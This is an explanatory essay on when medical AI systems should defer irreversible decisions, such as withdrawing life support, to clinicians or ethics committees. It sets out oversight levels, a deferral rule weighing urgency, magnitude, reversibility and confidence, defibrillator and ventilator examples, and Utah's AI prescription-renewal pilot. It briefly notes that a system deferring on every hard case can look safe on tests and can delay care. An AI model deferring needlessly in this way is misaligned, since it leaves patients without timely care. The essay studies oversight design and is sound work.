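# When an AI system should defer to clinicians or ethics committees on irreversible medical decisions

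## Which medical decisions are irreversible, and what it means for an AI system to defer

Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps hospitals read scans, adjust doses and predict which patients will get worse. Doctors can revisit most of the decisions that follow, for example by stopping a drug, changing a dose or repeating a scan. A few decisions, such as withdrawing life support or amputating a limb, are irreversible. An AI system defers when it leaves a decision to a human instead of making it or carrying it out. Anyone who builds or buys such a system has to decide when it should defer, to whom, and how much delay to accept.

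In a hypothetical case, an 85-year-old man has spent four weeks on a ventilator in intensive care, and his lungs are not recovering. He is too sedated to speak, he left no advance instructions, and his daughter lives abroad. His doctors can continue treatment, reassess after another week, or withdraw the ventilator. An AI system with access to his records recommends withdrawal. Following that recommendation would spare him weeks of treatment he would not have wanted if it is right, but if it is wrong, he would die when he could have gone home. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, note that withdrawing life-sustaining treatment foreseeably ends in death, and argue that such decisions should be as certain as reasonably possible.

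Similar software already exists in Amsterdam. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) asked 36 intensive care specialists and trainees at two hospitals to judge 25 hypothetical patients each, and fitted a statistical model to their choices. A doctor enters twelve criteria, such as age, frailty and expected damage to the heart and lungs, and a web page shows what share of colleagues would make each choice. In the paper's example, 9% would continue life support. The researchers show a share instead of giving advice, which they hope reduces the risk of merely reinforcing the majority view, and they reject using the tool to replace clinical judgement.

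The 9% measures how far Dutch doctors agree about paper cases, not the probability that stopping is right for this man. It also depends heavily on his values, and nobody can ask him about them. By the model's coefficients, changing the entry for his view of future physical disabilities from possibly acceptable to most likely unacceptable divides the odds of continuing treatment rather than withdrawing it by about 27.

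### Kinds of irreversibility

A medical decision is reversible to the extent that a later correction could undo the harm if the decision was wrong. Wrongly withdrawing life support is irreversible because a correction could undo none of the harm. Amputating a leg is also irreversible, since a prosthesis restores some function but not the leg.

Many decisions fall between fully reversible and irreversible. If a radiologist misses a small tumour and a colleague finds it a year later, treatment may undo part of the harm caused by the delay. If a repeat prescription for blood pressure tablets has the wrong dose, the doctor can correct it the next week, usually without lasting harm, but the same tablets may permanently harm a patient with failing kidneys. Because reversibility depends on the particular patient, a list of procedures can only approximate it. It can also change within minutes. A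 nurse who mistakenly switches off an infusion that maintains blood pressure can switch it back on, but this won't help once the patient's heart has been stopped for too long.

Not acting can be irreversible too. If a surgeon waits three days for advice about a gangrenous foot, the patient may die of infection, even though waiting seemed to keep every option open.

The man's doctors can keep him on the ventilator today and still withdraw it tomorrow, but they can't undo a mistaken withdrawal. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, one of Prince's co-authors, argues for a presumption in favour of treatment because no doctor can guarantee that treatment will fail, and the alternative is certain to be worse. The presumption has limits, since another patient may need the bed and, if the man would have refused this treatment, each extra week of it is a harm that no later decision can undo.

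In a time-limited trial, intensive care doctors continue treatment for a set period (a week, in the Amsterdam experiment) and then decide again. Thoral and colleagues found that doctors leaned towards this compromise when the prognosis was middling or uncertain. A trial postpones the irreversible decision until the doctors know more, but only if the patient is stable enough to survive that long. When a patient suddenly collapses, doctors can't wait a week to decide. In *Algor-ethics*, Montomoli, Bitondo and colleagues (2024) describe intensive care doctors who must decide whether to resuscitate or to withdraw treatment without hearing from the patient, and sometimes before they can speak to the closest relatives.

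### Informing, recommending and acting

How much an AI system leaves to humans depends first on what it produces. The American Medical Association (AMA) runs the code set with which doctors in the United States report their services, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which its editorial panel revised in May 2026, contains a usable scale. Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data and draws no conclusion. Augmentative software derives something new from the data, such as a risk score, without interpreting it independently. Autonomous software interprets the data by itself, and the AMA divides it into three levels:

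- Level I recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a doctor accepts or rejects.
- Level II gives a doctor a reasonable opportunity to stop an impending action before it happens.
- Level III starts treatment by itself and carries on unless a doctor steps in.

This scheme now applies to real products. The code set had one AI code in 2021. The panel has now accepted 43, including codes for insulin dosing, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

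The Amsterdam tool probably counts as augmentative, because it gives only a percentage. The imaginary system that recommends withdrawing the ventilator would already be autonomous at Level I, even though a doctor still makes the decision. At Level II, the ventilator would stop at noon unless somebody objected, so a doctor who was busy elsewhere would have the same effect as one who agreed.

These labels describe how a system is designed to be used, but actual practice can differ. A doctor who follows a risk score every time is in effect no longer making the decision. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. Prince and colleagues raise it as a danger in end-of-life care, where doctors may be tempted to defer to the software.

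### Human in, on and out of the loop

A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene, but the system acts without waiting for approval. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) illustrate both with clinical trials. When software screens candidates for a trial, they would put a researcher in the loop to check its selections against each patient's health and medical history. When software processes reports of non-serious side effects, they think a human on the loop is enough, with the software flagging reports that it cannot interpret or whose seriousness is unclear.

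The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority for organisations that deploy AI agents, describes four levels of human involvement. At the loosest level, the human is out of the loop: nobody approves decisions or watches them as they happen, though somebody may audit them afterwards.

All of these arrangements have drawbacks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest option, and it degrades into rubber-stamping when cases come quickly. Monitoring is more efficient, but it depends on people staying vigilant, and their vigilance fades. People who review only aggregate results notice harm to an individual late. The usual answer is to give more human attention to decisions with higher stakes. IMDA calls continuous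 oversight of everything impractical at scale and recommends human approval at checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

Another reason to require prior approval for irreversible decisions is that monitoring works only if the person who notices a mistake can still correct it. Someone who discovers an hour later that a system has withdrawn life support from the wrong patient is too late to save that patient and can only prevent the same mistake with others.

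Requiring a clinician's signature does not by itself give the clinician control over the decision. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* requires more than a clinician's presence in the loop. The clinician must also have enough information and opportunity to understand the decision, and the power to alter, suspend or reverse its consequences. Without these, the clinician may serve mainly as somebody to blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić use the term "moral crumple zone" for a position in which clinicians or patients take the blame for failures that began inside an opaque system.

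Deferral is a narrower idea than any of these arrangements. A hospital sets the human's role in advance for a whole class of decisions, whereas a system can defer case by case, deciding some and leaving others to a human. It may also be able to ask for more information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) reports experiments in which language models were given synthetic cases with incomplete clinical evidence and could decide, ask or defer to a clinician. For the man on the ventilator, asking his daughter a question might be more useful than handing the decision to a doctor who has as little information about his wishes as the system does.

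The same work points out that deferring inappropriately could delay care and add to clinicians' workload. The researchers had no clinically validated standard for when deferral is appropriate, so they scored it as the absence of a decision and gave it no credit as a correct one. The lack of a standard matters because a system that defers on every hard case looks safe on any test that counts only its own wrong answers.

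### Who can take the decision

The patient's decision comes first, provided he has decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand the relevant facts, weigh them and communicate a choice. A patient with capacity may refuse treatment that would save his life. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) gives the textbook example of Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood transfusions, and reports that most ethicists would respect a substantial interest of this kind even if death were certain.

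The man on the ventilator lacks capacity for now. If his doctors can safely lighten the sedation, he may be able to answer for himself, and that is worth trying before anyone else speaks for him. If he cannot answer, they look for an advance directive, a statement he made beforehand about which treatments he would accept or refuse. Prince and colleagues write that most intensive care patients have none. They also cite research in which only about 70% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable over time, so even a clear directive can be out of date.

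Without a directive, the decision often falls to a surrogate, commonly a close relative, who decides for a patient who cannot. The daughter knows things about her father that no medical record holds, but she may still misjudge what he would want. In the studies that Prince and colleagues cite, surrogates misjudge the patient's preferences in a third to a half of cases, and guilt, religious belief or unreasonable hope can lead families to prolong treatment. Prince and colleagues also call surrogates no more reliable than chance, but for a yes-or-no question that fits only the upper end of the range, where surrogates are wrong half the time.

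The treating clinicians have examined the patient, see how he changes from day to day, and can act within minutes. Their forecasts are less reliable than these advantages suggest, because prognoses near the end of life are often inaccurate. They can escalate by passing the case to someone with more authority, expertise or time. A colleague who has not spent four weeks on the case may notice what the team has stopped seeing. The choice of colleague can matter. In the Amsterdam experiment, trainees gave significantly more weight to frailty at admission than specialists did, although only ten trainees took part.

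An ethics committee is a hospital group of clinicians, ethicists and others that advises on disputed cases and in some places decides them. It is better suited to conflicts of values than to disagreements about prognosis. Because it takes time to convene, some procedures begin with quicker steps. *How to introduce medical ethics at the bedside* describes METAP, a four-level model in which staff with an ethical concern start with a short guide and its checklists, and rely on their own competence before requesting an ethics consultation. Critics object that a committee merely moves the decision to more doctors, usually without outside review. This objection is strongest where, as in Texas, doctors may consult a committee and then withdraw treatment they judge futile.

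Much of the reasoning in such cases draws on four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed in 1979. Beneficence requires clinicians to promote the patient's welfare, and non-maleficence requires them to avoid harming him. Respect for autonomy protects his choices. Justice concerns fairness, including the fair use of scarce treatment. Each principle is binding unless it conflicts with another, and there is no fixed ranking for resolving conflicts. For the man on the ventilator, beneficence favours treatment if he can recover, while non-maleficence is a reason not to put him through weeks of distress without benefit. Respecting his autonomy means considering what he would have chosen, and justice requires considering anyone waiting for the bed.

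An AI system can help with the facts in that list, above all the prognosis, but it cannot work out from the prognosis how much the other considerations should count. Prince and colleagues accept that machine learning may improve estimates of survival, but deny that it can determine how small a chance is too small to justify continuing treatment. They leave final responsibility with doctors or courts. Hospitals have mostly kept to this division so far. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* links the tendency to leave end-of-life decisions to humans with the heavy responsibility, the need for empathetic conversation and the particular context of each case. Designers of more independent systems would have to write the division down, and *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) proposes explicit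 conditions for human override and a structured profile of each patient's preferences.

### Urgency, magnitude, reversibility and confidence

Besides reversibility, three factors affect whether a system should defer. Urgency is how fast the patient's prospects worsen while a decision is pending. Magnitude is how much harm a wrong decision would do. Confidence is the probability the system assigns to its choice being right.

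The size of a harm is distinct from its reversibility. A patient may recover completely within days from a severe allergic reaction, which is a much larger harm than the permanent loss of a fingertip. In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu separate the severity of a possible harm from its probability and from the uncertainty about both, and they want stricter human oversight as the risk rises.

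Confidence is the hardest of the four to judge. A system may have good reason to put the man's chance of leaving hospital alive at 3% and still have little reason to be confident that withdrawal is right, because whether 3% is worth another month on a ventilator depends on him. Stated confidence should also be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. If a system reports 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time, it will keep decisions that it should hand over.

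High magnitude and low reversibility are reasons to leave a decision to a human, while urgency is a reason to leave it to whoever can decide soonest, so any formula that combines the four factors has to account for the harm of delay. The condition of the man on the ventilator changes over days, so taking a day to reach his daughter does him little harm. If he had started to bleed heavily overnight, a system could usefully have deferred only to the doctor in the room.

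## How urgency, magnitude, reversibility and confidence combine into a rule

When an AI system has settled on a choice for a patient, it can act at once or pass the choice to a human for review. Deferring is worthwhile if the review prevents more harm than it causes through delay and lost clinician time. Six quantities are enough to write that comparison down:

- pA is the probability that the system's choice is wrong.
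- pH is the probability that the choice is still wrong after human review.
- M is the harm that a wrong choice would do.
- r is the share of that harm that a later correction could undo.
- D is the expected harm of waiting for the review.
- c is the cost of the review itself, mainly clinicians' time that other patients could have had.

### Deriving the rule

If the system acts alone, the expected harm is pA × M, where pA is the probability that it is wrong and M is the harm from a mistake. For example, if it is wrong one time in ten and each mistake shortens a patient's life by ten years, its patients lose an average of one year each. If doctors can undo a fraction r of the harm, the expected harm falls to pA × M × (1 − r).

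If a human reviews the choice first, the lasting harm from errors becomes pH × M × (1 − r), but the patient also bears the delay and somebody has to do the review. The total is pH × M × (1 − r) + D + c. Deferring is better when this total is smaller than the harm of acting alone, which means:

**(pA − pH) × M × (1 − r) > D + c**

The left side is the lasting harm that review prevents, and the right side is the burden of review. M, D and c must be measured in the same unit. Percentage points of survival work when death is the main harm. Pain and lost independence need some common scale, and choosing one involves a value judgement.

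The rule accounts for the system's confidence through pA, which is one minus the stated confidence if that confidence is calibrated. It accounts for urgency through D, which is larger when the patient worsens faster or the wait is longer. A hospital can therefore lower D by finding a reviewer who answers faster.

Doubling the magnitude M doubles the benefit of review, while raising the reversibility r from zero to 0.9 cuts it to a tenth. Only corrections that somebody will actually make should count towards r, because a wrong dose that nobody notices does permanent harm even if it would have been easy to fix. Pain that a patient suffers before the correction also counts as irreversible harm.

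### When review gains nothing

A reviewer can correct a wrong choice, but can also overrule a right one. If the reviewer corrects a share s of the system's wrong choices and spoils a share f of its right ones, then:

**pA − pH = pA × s − (1 − pA) × f**

Suppose the system is wrong in 4 cases out of 100 and the reviewer corrects 80% of those mistakes. Review then prevents about three errors. But if the reviewer also overrules more than one in thirty of the 96 correct decisions, review causes more errors than it prevents. A more accurate system is harder for a reviewer to improve on.

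When pH is no lower than pA, the left side of the rule is zero or negative, and the delay doesn't benefit the patient. Raising M doesn't help, because it only multiplies any loss. High stakes justify a human check only if the check lowers the error rate, and researchers have to measure whether it does.

*When time is of the essence* (Wabro, Herrmann and Winkler, 2024) argues from a surgical case that clinicians in time-critical settings often cannot properly consider a system's explanations. If so, urgency weakens the case for review both by raising D and by causing reviewers to catch fewer mistakes.

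### Chow's reject option and the treatment threshold

An earlier version of this rule comes from computer science. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best policy for a pattern recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Rejecting more inputs reduces errors but leaves more work for somebody else. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* frames this as minimising expected loss. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of t, the classifier should reject an input whenever its probability of being wrong exceeds t.

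That is the deferral rule when the reviewer is infallible, the harm is irreversible and asking carries a fixed penalty. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) motivate the reject option with tumour diagnosis, where a misdiagnosis has severe consequences and a reliable answer takes expertise. In a hospital, the expert can also be wrong and the patient may deteriorate while the expert decides, so the rule needs terms for both, pH and D.

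Pauker and Kassirer developed a similar rule in medicine for how sure a doctor must be of a diagnosis before treating. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set out the derivation in *The threshold model revisited*. Treatment brings a net benefit B to a patient who has the disease and does a net harm H to one who does not. If the probability of disease is p, the expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. They are equal when p = 1 / (1 + B/H), and the doctor should treat above that point. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, so a doctor can be right to treat a disease that the patient probably does not have. An AI system's confidence should likewise be compared with a threshold based on the benefits and harms of the particular decision, since 90% may be ample for one decision and far too low for another.

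Their later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds the option of a test. Testing makes sense only between two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor withholds treatment without testing, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor treats without testing.

Human review works like a test of the system's choice. The US National Academies explain that a test is useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. In their example, the probability is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one, a difference many physicians would consider too small to justify the test for diagnosis. Similarly, convening an ethics committee only adds delay and cost if the committee would reach the same decision whatever it heard.

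### A defibrillator with seconds to decide

An automated external defibrillator (AED) reads a collapsed person's heart rhythm and works out whether a shock could help. A shock can end ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, but it does nothing for a heart with no electrical activity. In most models, a bystander presses the button to deliver the shock. Researchers have built machine learning algorithms to read the rhythm, but *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that manufacturers had put them into AEDs. The older algorithms are still a good test of the rule because researchers have measured most of its inputs.

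*Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (2024) covers 3,723 people in a Dutch registry whose witnessed cardiac arrest began with ventricular fibrillation. Each extra minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6% relative reduction in the probability of leaving hospital alive, so a 30% chance would fall to about 28%.

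The American Heart Association's accuracy goals for shock algorithms, as Didon and colleagues report them, are to detect more than 90% of ventricular fibrillation and to withhold the shock in more than 99% of normal rhythms and more than 95% of other rhythms that a shock cannot help. The strictest goal protects people whose hearts are beating normally, who have the most to lose from a shock. The device that Didon and colleagues tested with the Paris Fire Brigade met all three goals, detecting 94.9% of fibrillation.

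In ordinary use, both a device and its operator can cause errors. Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, examined 1,091 recommendations to shock and found that 44 (4%) were wrong. Operators caused 28 of these errors and the devices caused 15.

Suppose an AED had to send its recording to a doctor and wait two minutes for approval. Take pA as 4% and assume, for illustration, that an immediate shock gives the patient a 30% chance of survival. The two-minute delay lowers that chance to 26.5%, a loss of 3.5 percentage points. The loss occurs only in the 96% of cases where the shock is right, so D is about 3.4 points.

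Review still does more harm than good under assumptions that favour it. If the doctor never errs and a wrong shock destroys the patient's whole 30-point chance, review prevents 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 points of harm, about a third of the harm the delay causes. The doctor would have to answer within about 40 seconds to break even. A wrong shock probably does far less damage than that, since only two of the 44 wrong recommendations led to a shock that changed the patient's rhythm. If a wrong shock lowers the patient's chance by 5 points (also an illustrative figure), the doctor would have to answer within about seven seconds.

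Bailly and Derkenne tested 179 physicians on simulated cases, and the median physician recognised 88% of the rhythms that needed a shock and 86% of those that did not. With those figures for s and f in the formula, review would raise the error rate from 4% to about 12%. This is only a rough estimate. The median physician recognised every case of coarse ventricular fibrillation, the more obvious kind, so most misses were presumably on harder rhythms than an AED typically has to classify.

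Even requiring a bystander to press a button can mean that a patient gets no shock. Zijlstra and colleagues found that no shock followed in 5% of the cases where an AED recommended one, most often because the operator failed to deliver it. They suggest that fully automatic devices might prevent most AED errors. But the button does not seem to delay the shock. In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, students who had received brief instruction took 55 seconds to deliver a shock with a button and 60 seconds with a fully automatic device. A bystander can also see that somebody is touching the patient.

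An implanted defibrillator delivers shocks without anyone's approval. In *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*, Frodi, Diederichsen and colleagues (2024) followed 2,998 patients in Copenhagen for a median of 4.3 years. In that time, 12.1% had at least one appropriate shock and 2.7% had at least one inappropriate shock, a rate of 0.49 per 100 patient-years. Inappropriate shocks can be more common with newer devices. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports a first-year rate of 7.1% for a type whose wire runs outside the heart and blood vessels.

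The harm of a wrong shock is harder to estimate than its frequency. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* describes shocks as highly distressing and often traumatic. According to *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, older studies linked inappropriate shocks to a 1.5- to 2-fold increase in mortality, but a later analysis of five trials found a higher risk of death only after a first appropriate shock. M is therefore quite uncertain, but this hardly affects whether to defer, because a patient in fibrillation cannot wait for a doctor to review the recording.

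One kind of defibrillator, worn as a vest, sounds an alarm for at least 30 seconds before it delivers a shock, and a patient who is still conscious can press a button to stop the shock. In *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, Kovacs, Burri and colleagues (2021) found that of 2,996 recordings lasting 30 seconds or longer, 91% were artefacts and only 3.7% were dangerous rhythms, but no patient received an inappropriate shock. If the Dutch rate applies here, an unconscious patient loses about 3% of his chance of survival during a 30-second wait.

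The vest's review works because the wearer has information the vest lacks, namely that he is awake. The review also burdens him, since 45% of patients had three or more alarms a month.

### A ventilator with two days to spare

The 85-year-old man on the ventilator is in the opposite position. The numbers here are illustrative, with 100 points standing for the loss of a recovery he would have valued. The system recommends withdrawal and has a 15% chance of being wrong. Waiting two days would allow a second specialist to examine him and his doctors to reach his daughter, which would lower the chance of a wrong decision to 5%. For a withdrawal, r is zero. Two more days under sedation count as a loss of 1 point for him, and the review counts as a loss of another.

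Review prevents (0.15 − 0.05) × 100 = 10 points of expected harm, and its drawbacks amount to 2 points, so the system should defer. The estimates could be far off without changing this conclusion, since a review that lowered the error rate by only three percentage points would still be worthwhile. But each day of waiting adds half a point to the drawbacks, so they equal the benefit after 18 days, or sooner if another patient needs the bed.

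The answer also depends on what the system recommends. If it recommends continuing until tomorrow, a mistake does the man only half a point of harm, which is too little to justify a review on its own. The system might therefore reasonably continue his treatment without asking but need approval to stop it. However, thirty such choices in a row could add up to a month of treatment he never wanted, because review never seemed worthwhile on any single day. A fixed date for human review would prevent this.

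### The value of keeping an option open

The two days help the man's doctors mainly by giving them new information rather than more human judgement. Suppose a second specialist who read the same records today would lower the chance of error only from 15% to 12%. The remaining seven points of improvement would come from what the doctors learn during the two days, such as how his lungs respond and what his daughter reports.

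Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wilderness that a developer could build on now or later. Building destroys the wilderness for good, but a developer who waits can still build next year and may know more by then about what the wilderness is worth. The chance to learn gives waiting a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a real prospect of learning more.

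The rule omits this value if pH describes a review of today's evidence. If pH already reflects what the doctors will know in two days, the rule includes the value, and a separate term would count it twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of similar double counting in the treatment threshold when the same outcome defines both the disease and the harm.

Option value is a reason to wait, but not necessarily a reason to ask a human, because a system could get some of the same benefit by waiting two days and running again. So besides acting or deferring, it can take a provisional, reversible step. For the man on the ventilator, that step is a time-limited trial.

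A version of this exists even for cardiac arrest. The Paris device first analyses the rhythm while rescuers are still compressing the chest, which distorts the signal. If it detects a rhythm that needs a shock, it calls for a pause and analyses a clean signal for five seconds. By Didon and colleagues' counts, 117 of 497 initial findings in favour of a shock (24%) were wrong. After the second analysis, the device's decision was wrong in only nine of those cases.

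A needless pause lasted a median of ten seconds, which would remove about 1% of a patient's chance of survival at the Dutch rate. On the earlier illustrative figures, the second look prevents about 1.1 points of harm and causes less than 0.3. The rule therefore supports a ten-second check by the machine itself, even though it rejects a two-minute call to a doctor. Clean signals can make detection much more reliable. In *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*, another manufacturer's algorithm detected all ventricular fibrillation in clean recordings but only 72% when chest compressions disturbed them.

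Waiting can also show that no treatment is necessary. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) summarises a trial of how long implanted defibrillators should wait before treating a heart rate of 170 to 199 beats a minute. Conventional devices waited 2.5 seconds, and others waited as long as 60 seconds. The longer delay reduced inappropriate treatment and also lowered the share of patients who received appropriate pacing (a milder treatment than a shock) from 18% to 2%. Fainting was equally common in both groups. With the longer delay, 4.3% of patients died, compared with 6.6% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

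Many of these fast rhythms had presumably stopped by themselves, so a minute's delay did almost no harm. In ventricular fibrillation, the same delay lowers the patient's chance of survival by 6%. A designer therefore has to estimate D separately for each condition the device may encounter.

Delay has option value only if new information might arrive and could change the decision. A team that waits another week only because nobody wants to decide accepts the harms of waiting without gaining any benefit.

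### Frameworks that scale oversight to risk

Published frameworks mostly classify whole systems by risk rather than individual decisions. Allen and colleagues multiply a harm's probability, severity and uncertainty, do the same for benefits, and place the system in one of three tiers. A minimal-risk system needs little human oversight beyond monitoring. Moderate- and high-risk systems need a human in the loop and approval from a research ethics committee. The framework deliberately sets no numerical cut-offs, to stay flexible across clinical settings.

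This scheme multiplies risk by uncertainty, which is one divided by confidence, so weak evidence makes a risk larger. Taken literally, it also makes a benefit larger when the evidence for it is weak, which cannot be the intention.

The tiers also don't track irreversibility closely. Software that writes discharge summaries is rated minimal risk and software that selects embryos high risk, but a system that allocates livers for transplant is rated only moderate, even though Allen and colleagues note that its mistakes could be a matter of life or death. One reason is that the tiers also reflect how far a system departs from existing practice. They help a hospital decide how much evidence to require before installing a system, but they are less useful for an urgent decision about a particular patient because they don't account for the harm of delay.

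Their example shows how the two approaches could fit together. A hypothetical chatbot seeks patients' consent before surgery. The hospital would start with a human in the loop for everything, so the surgeon would review every conversation. Once the hospital knew how often the chatbot was wrong, it might move to case-by-case deferral, with the surgeon reviewing only the conversations that the chatbot, a clinician or the patient had flagged as difficult.

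Singapore's guidance on AI agents recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, so in effect it is based only on magnitude (M) and reversibility (r). That is a reasonable default when nobody has measured urgency and confidence, but it would give the wrong answer for a defibrillator, which has to act quickly.

### Objections to the rule

Nobody knows most of the rule's inputs for a particular patient. Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the treatment threshold, saying that the benefits and harms lie in the future, so doctors must rely on data from groups of patients. They add that clinicians have not widely used the original model because its thresholds looked implausible compared with the ones doctors act on. The inputs for deferral are even harder to know, because after treatment is withdrawn nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered.

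*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. The tests used remote-sensing images, but an obvious medical counterpart is to require more confidence for "withdraw" than for "continue".

The rule only requires knowing which side is larger. In both worked examples, the answer stays the same even when the inputs change substantially, and a hospital can calculate how much an input would have to change to alter the answer. If a plausible value would alter it, the hospital at least knows which input to measure. A hospital that doesn't use the formula still relies on estimates. If it sends every withdrawal decision to a doctor, it is assuming, explicitly or not, that doctors lower the error rate and that the delay does little harm.

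This reply works less well for M, which depends partly on values. Djulbegovic and colleagues let the patient decide how heavily to weigh the harms of treatment against those of the disease. Allen and colleagues start with how a reasonable person would rank the outcomes, then adjust the ranking through focus groups with patients and the public. Neither method shows what this man would have said about another month on a ventilator.

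Another objection is that the reviewer and the AI system may make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1% of cases, and a review can expose most of the system's mistakes. If their errors coincide completely, it exposes none. Their errors are likely to coincide when the reviewer reads the same notes as the system and shares the assumptions behind its training data.

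The formula can account for this if s is estimated from the cases the system gets wrong, not from the doctor's overall accuracy. A reviewer with different evidence is therefore more useful than a second reader of the same file, even a more senior one. For the man on the ventilator, that reviewer would be his daughter, or a specialist who examines him before seeing the system's recommendation.

The last objection concerns rights. If a patient with capacity refuses a ventilator, his refusal should not be weighed against his chance of survival. Giving M an enormous value whenever somebody overrides a refusal does not solve the problem, because a large enough D would still outweigh it and the formula would permit the override.

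When a patient has refused a ventilator, it is better to apply the refusal before the rule. The refusal removes the ventilator from the options, and no system, doctor or committee may restore it because it scores well. The rule then applies to the remaining options and to factual questions about the refusal, such as whether the patient has capacity and whether he meant his words to cover this situation. An AI system can get those questions wrong, and a mistake could kill him or deny him his right to refuse. Unless he is deteriorating by the minute, a clinician usually has time to go and ask him.

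## Repeat prescriptions in Utah: removing the doctor in stages

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews repeat prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the United States that lets an AI system legally take part in such decisions.

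Renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets is very different from withdrawing a ventilator. A doctor can usually correct a wrong renewal, most patients ask for one before they run out, and a single mistake rarely does much harm. If the deferral rule is right, an AI system should be able to make many of these decisions alone. Utah is testing this by removing the doctor's review in stages.

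State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the pilot depends on a temporary waiver. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the waiver's terms. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. Either the office or the company can end it at any time.

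### What the system may renew and when it escalates

A patient proves their identity online and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed medicines. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any laboratory tests they should have had. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

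The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The system must escalate a request to a doctor in any of these situations:

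- Surescripts has a more recent prescription, for example with a different dose.
- The case falls outside the guidelines or is too complex.
- Pieces of information conflict.
- The patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing complications.

Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it to one. But if the system cannot identify the patient or read the label, it rejects the request and offers a technical support address, so those patients don't reach a doctor through the pilot. The agreement also doesn't define what counts as too complex. It refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" without giving any.

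Escalation is a small burden on patients here. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients whose requests the system does not clear can see a doctor by video for free. Utah pharmacists can also dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. Someone about to run out can therefore keep taking the drug while waiting for a doctor.

Delay matters more for people who have no doctor to ask. The office's memorandum cites estimates that 22% of Utah adults lack a primary care provider and that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year nationally. Easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including being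 unable to afford the medicine.

### The three phases of review

Schedule B of the agreement sets out how the doctor's role shrinks:

- **Phase one** covers the first 250 patients. A doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase two** covers the next 1,000 patients. The system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and doctors review every decision afterwards.
- **Phase three** covers everyone after that. Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases each quarter and assess the whole system once a year.

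The doctor is in the loop in phase one, roughly on the loop in phase two, and out of the loop for most renewals by phase three.

Two news reports differ from the agreement on which cases doctors must review. Medical Economics says doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the agreement sets the threshold at the first 250 patients processed through the system, whatever drugs they take. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case in that phase.

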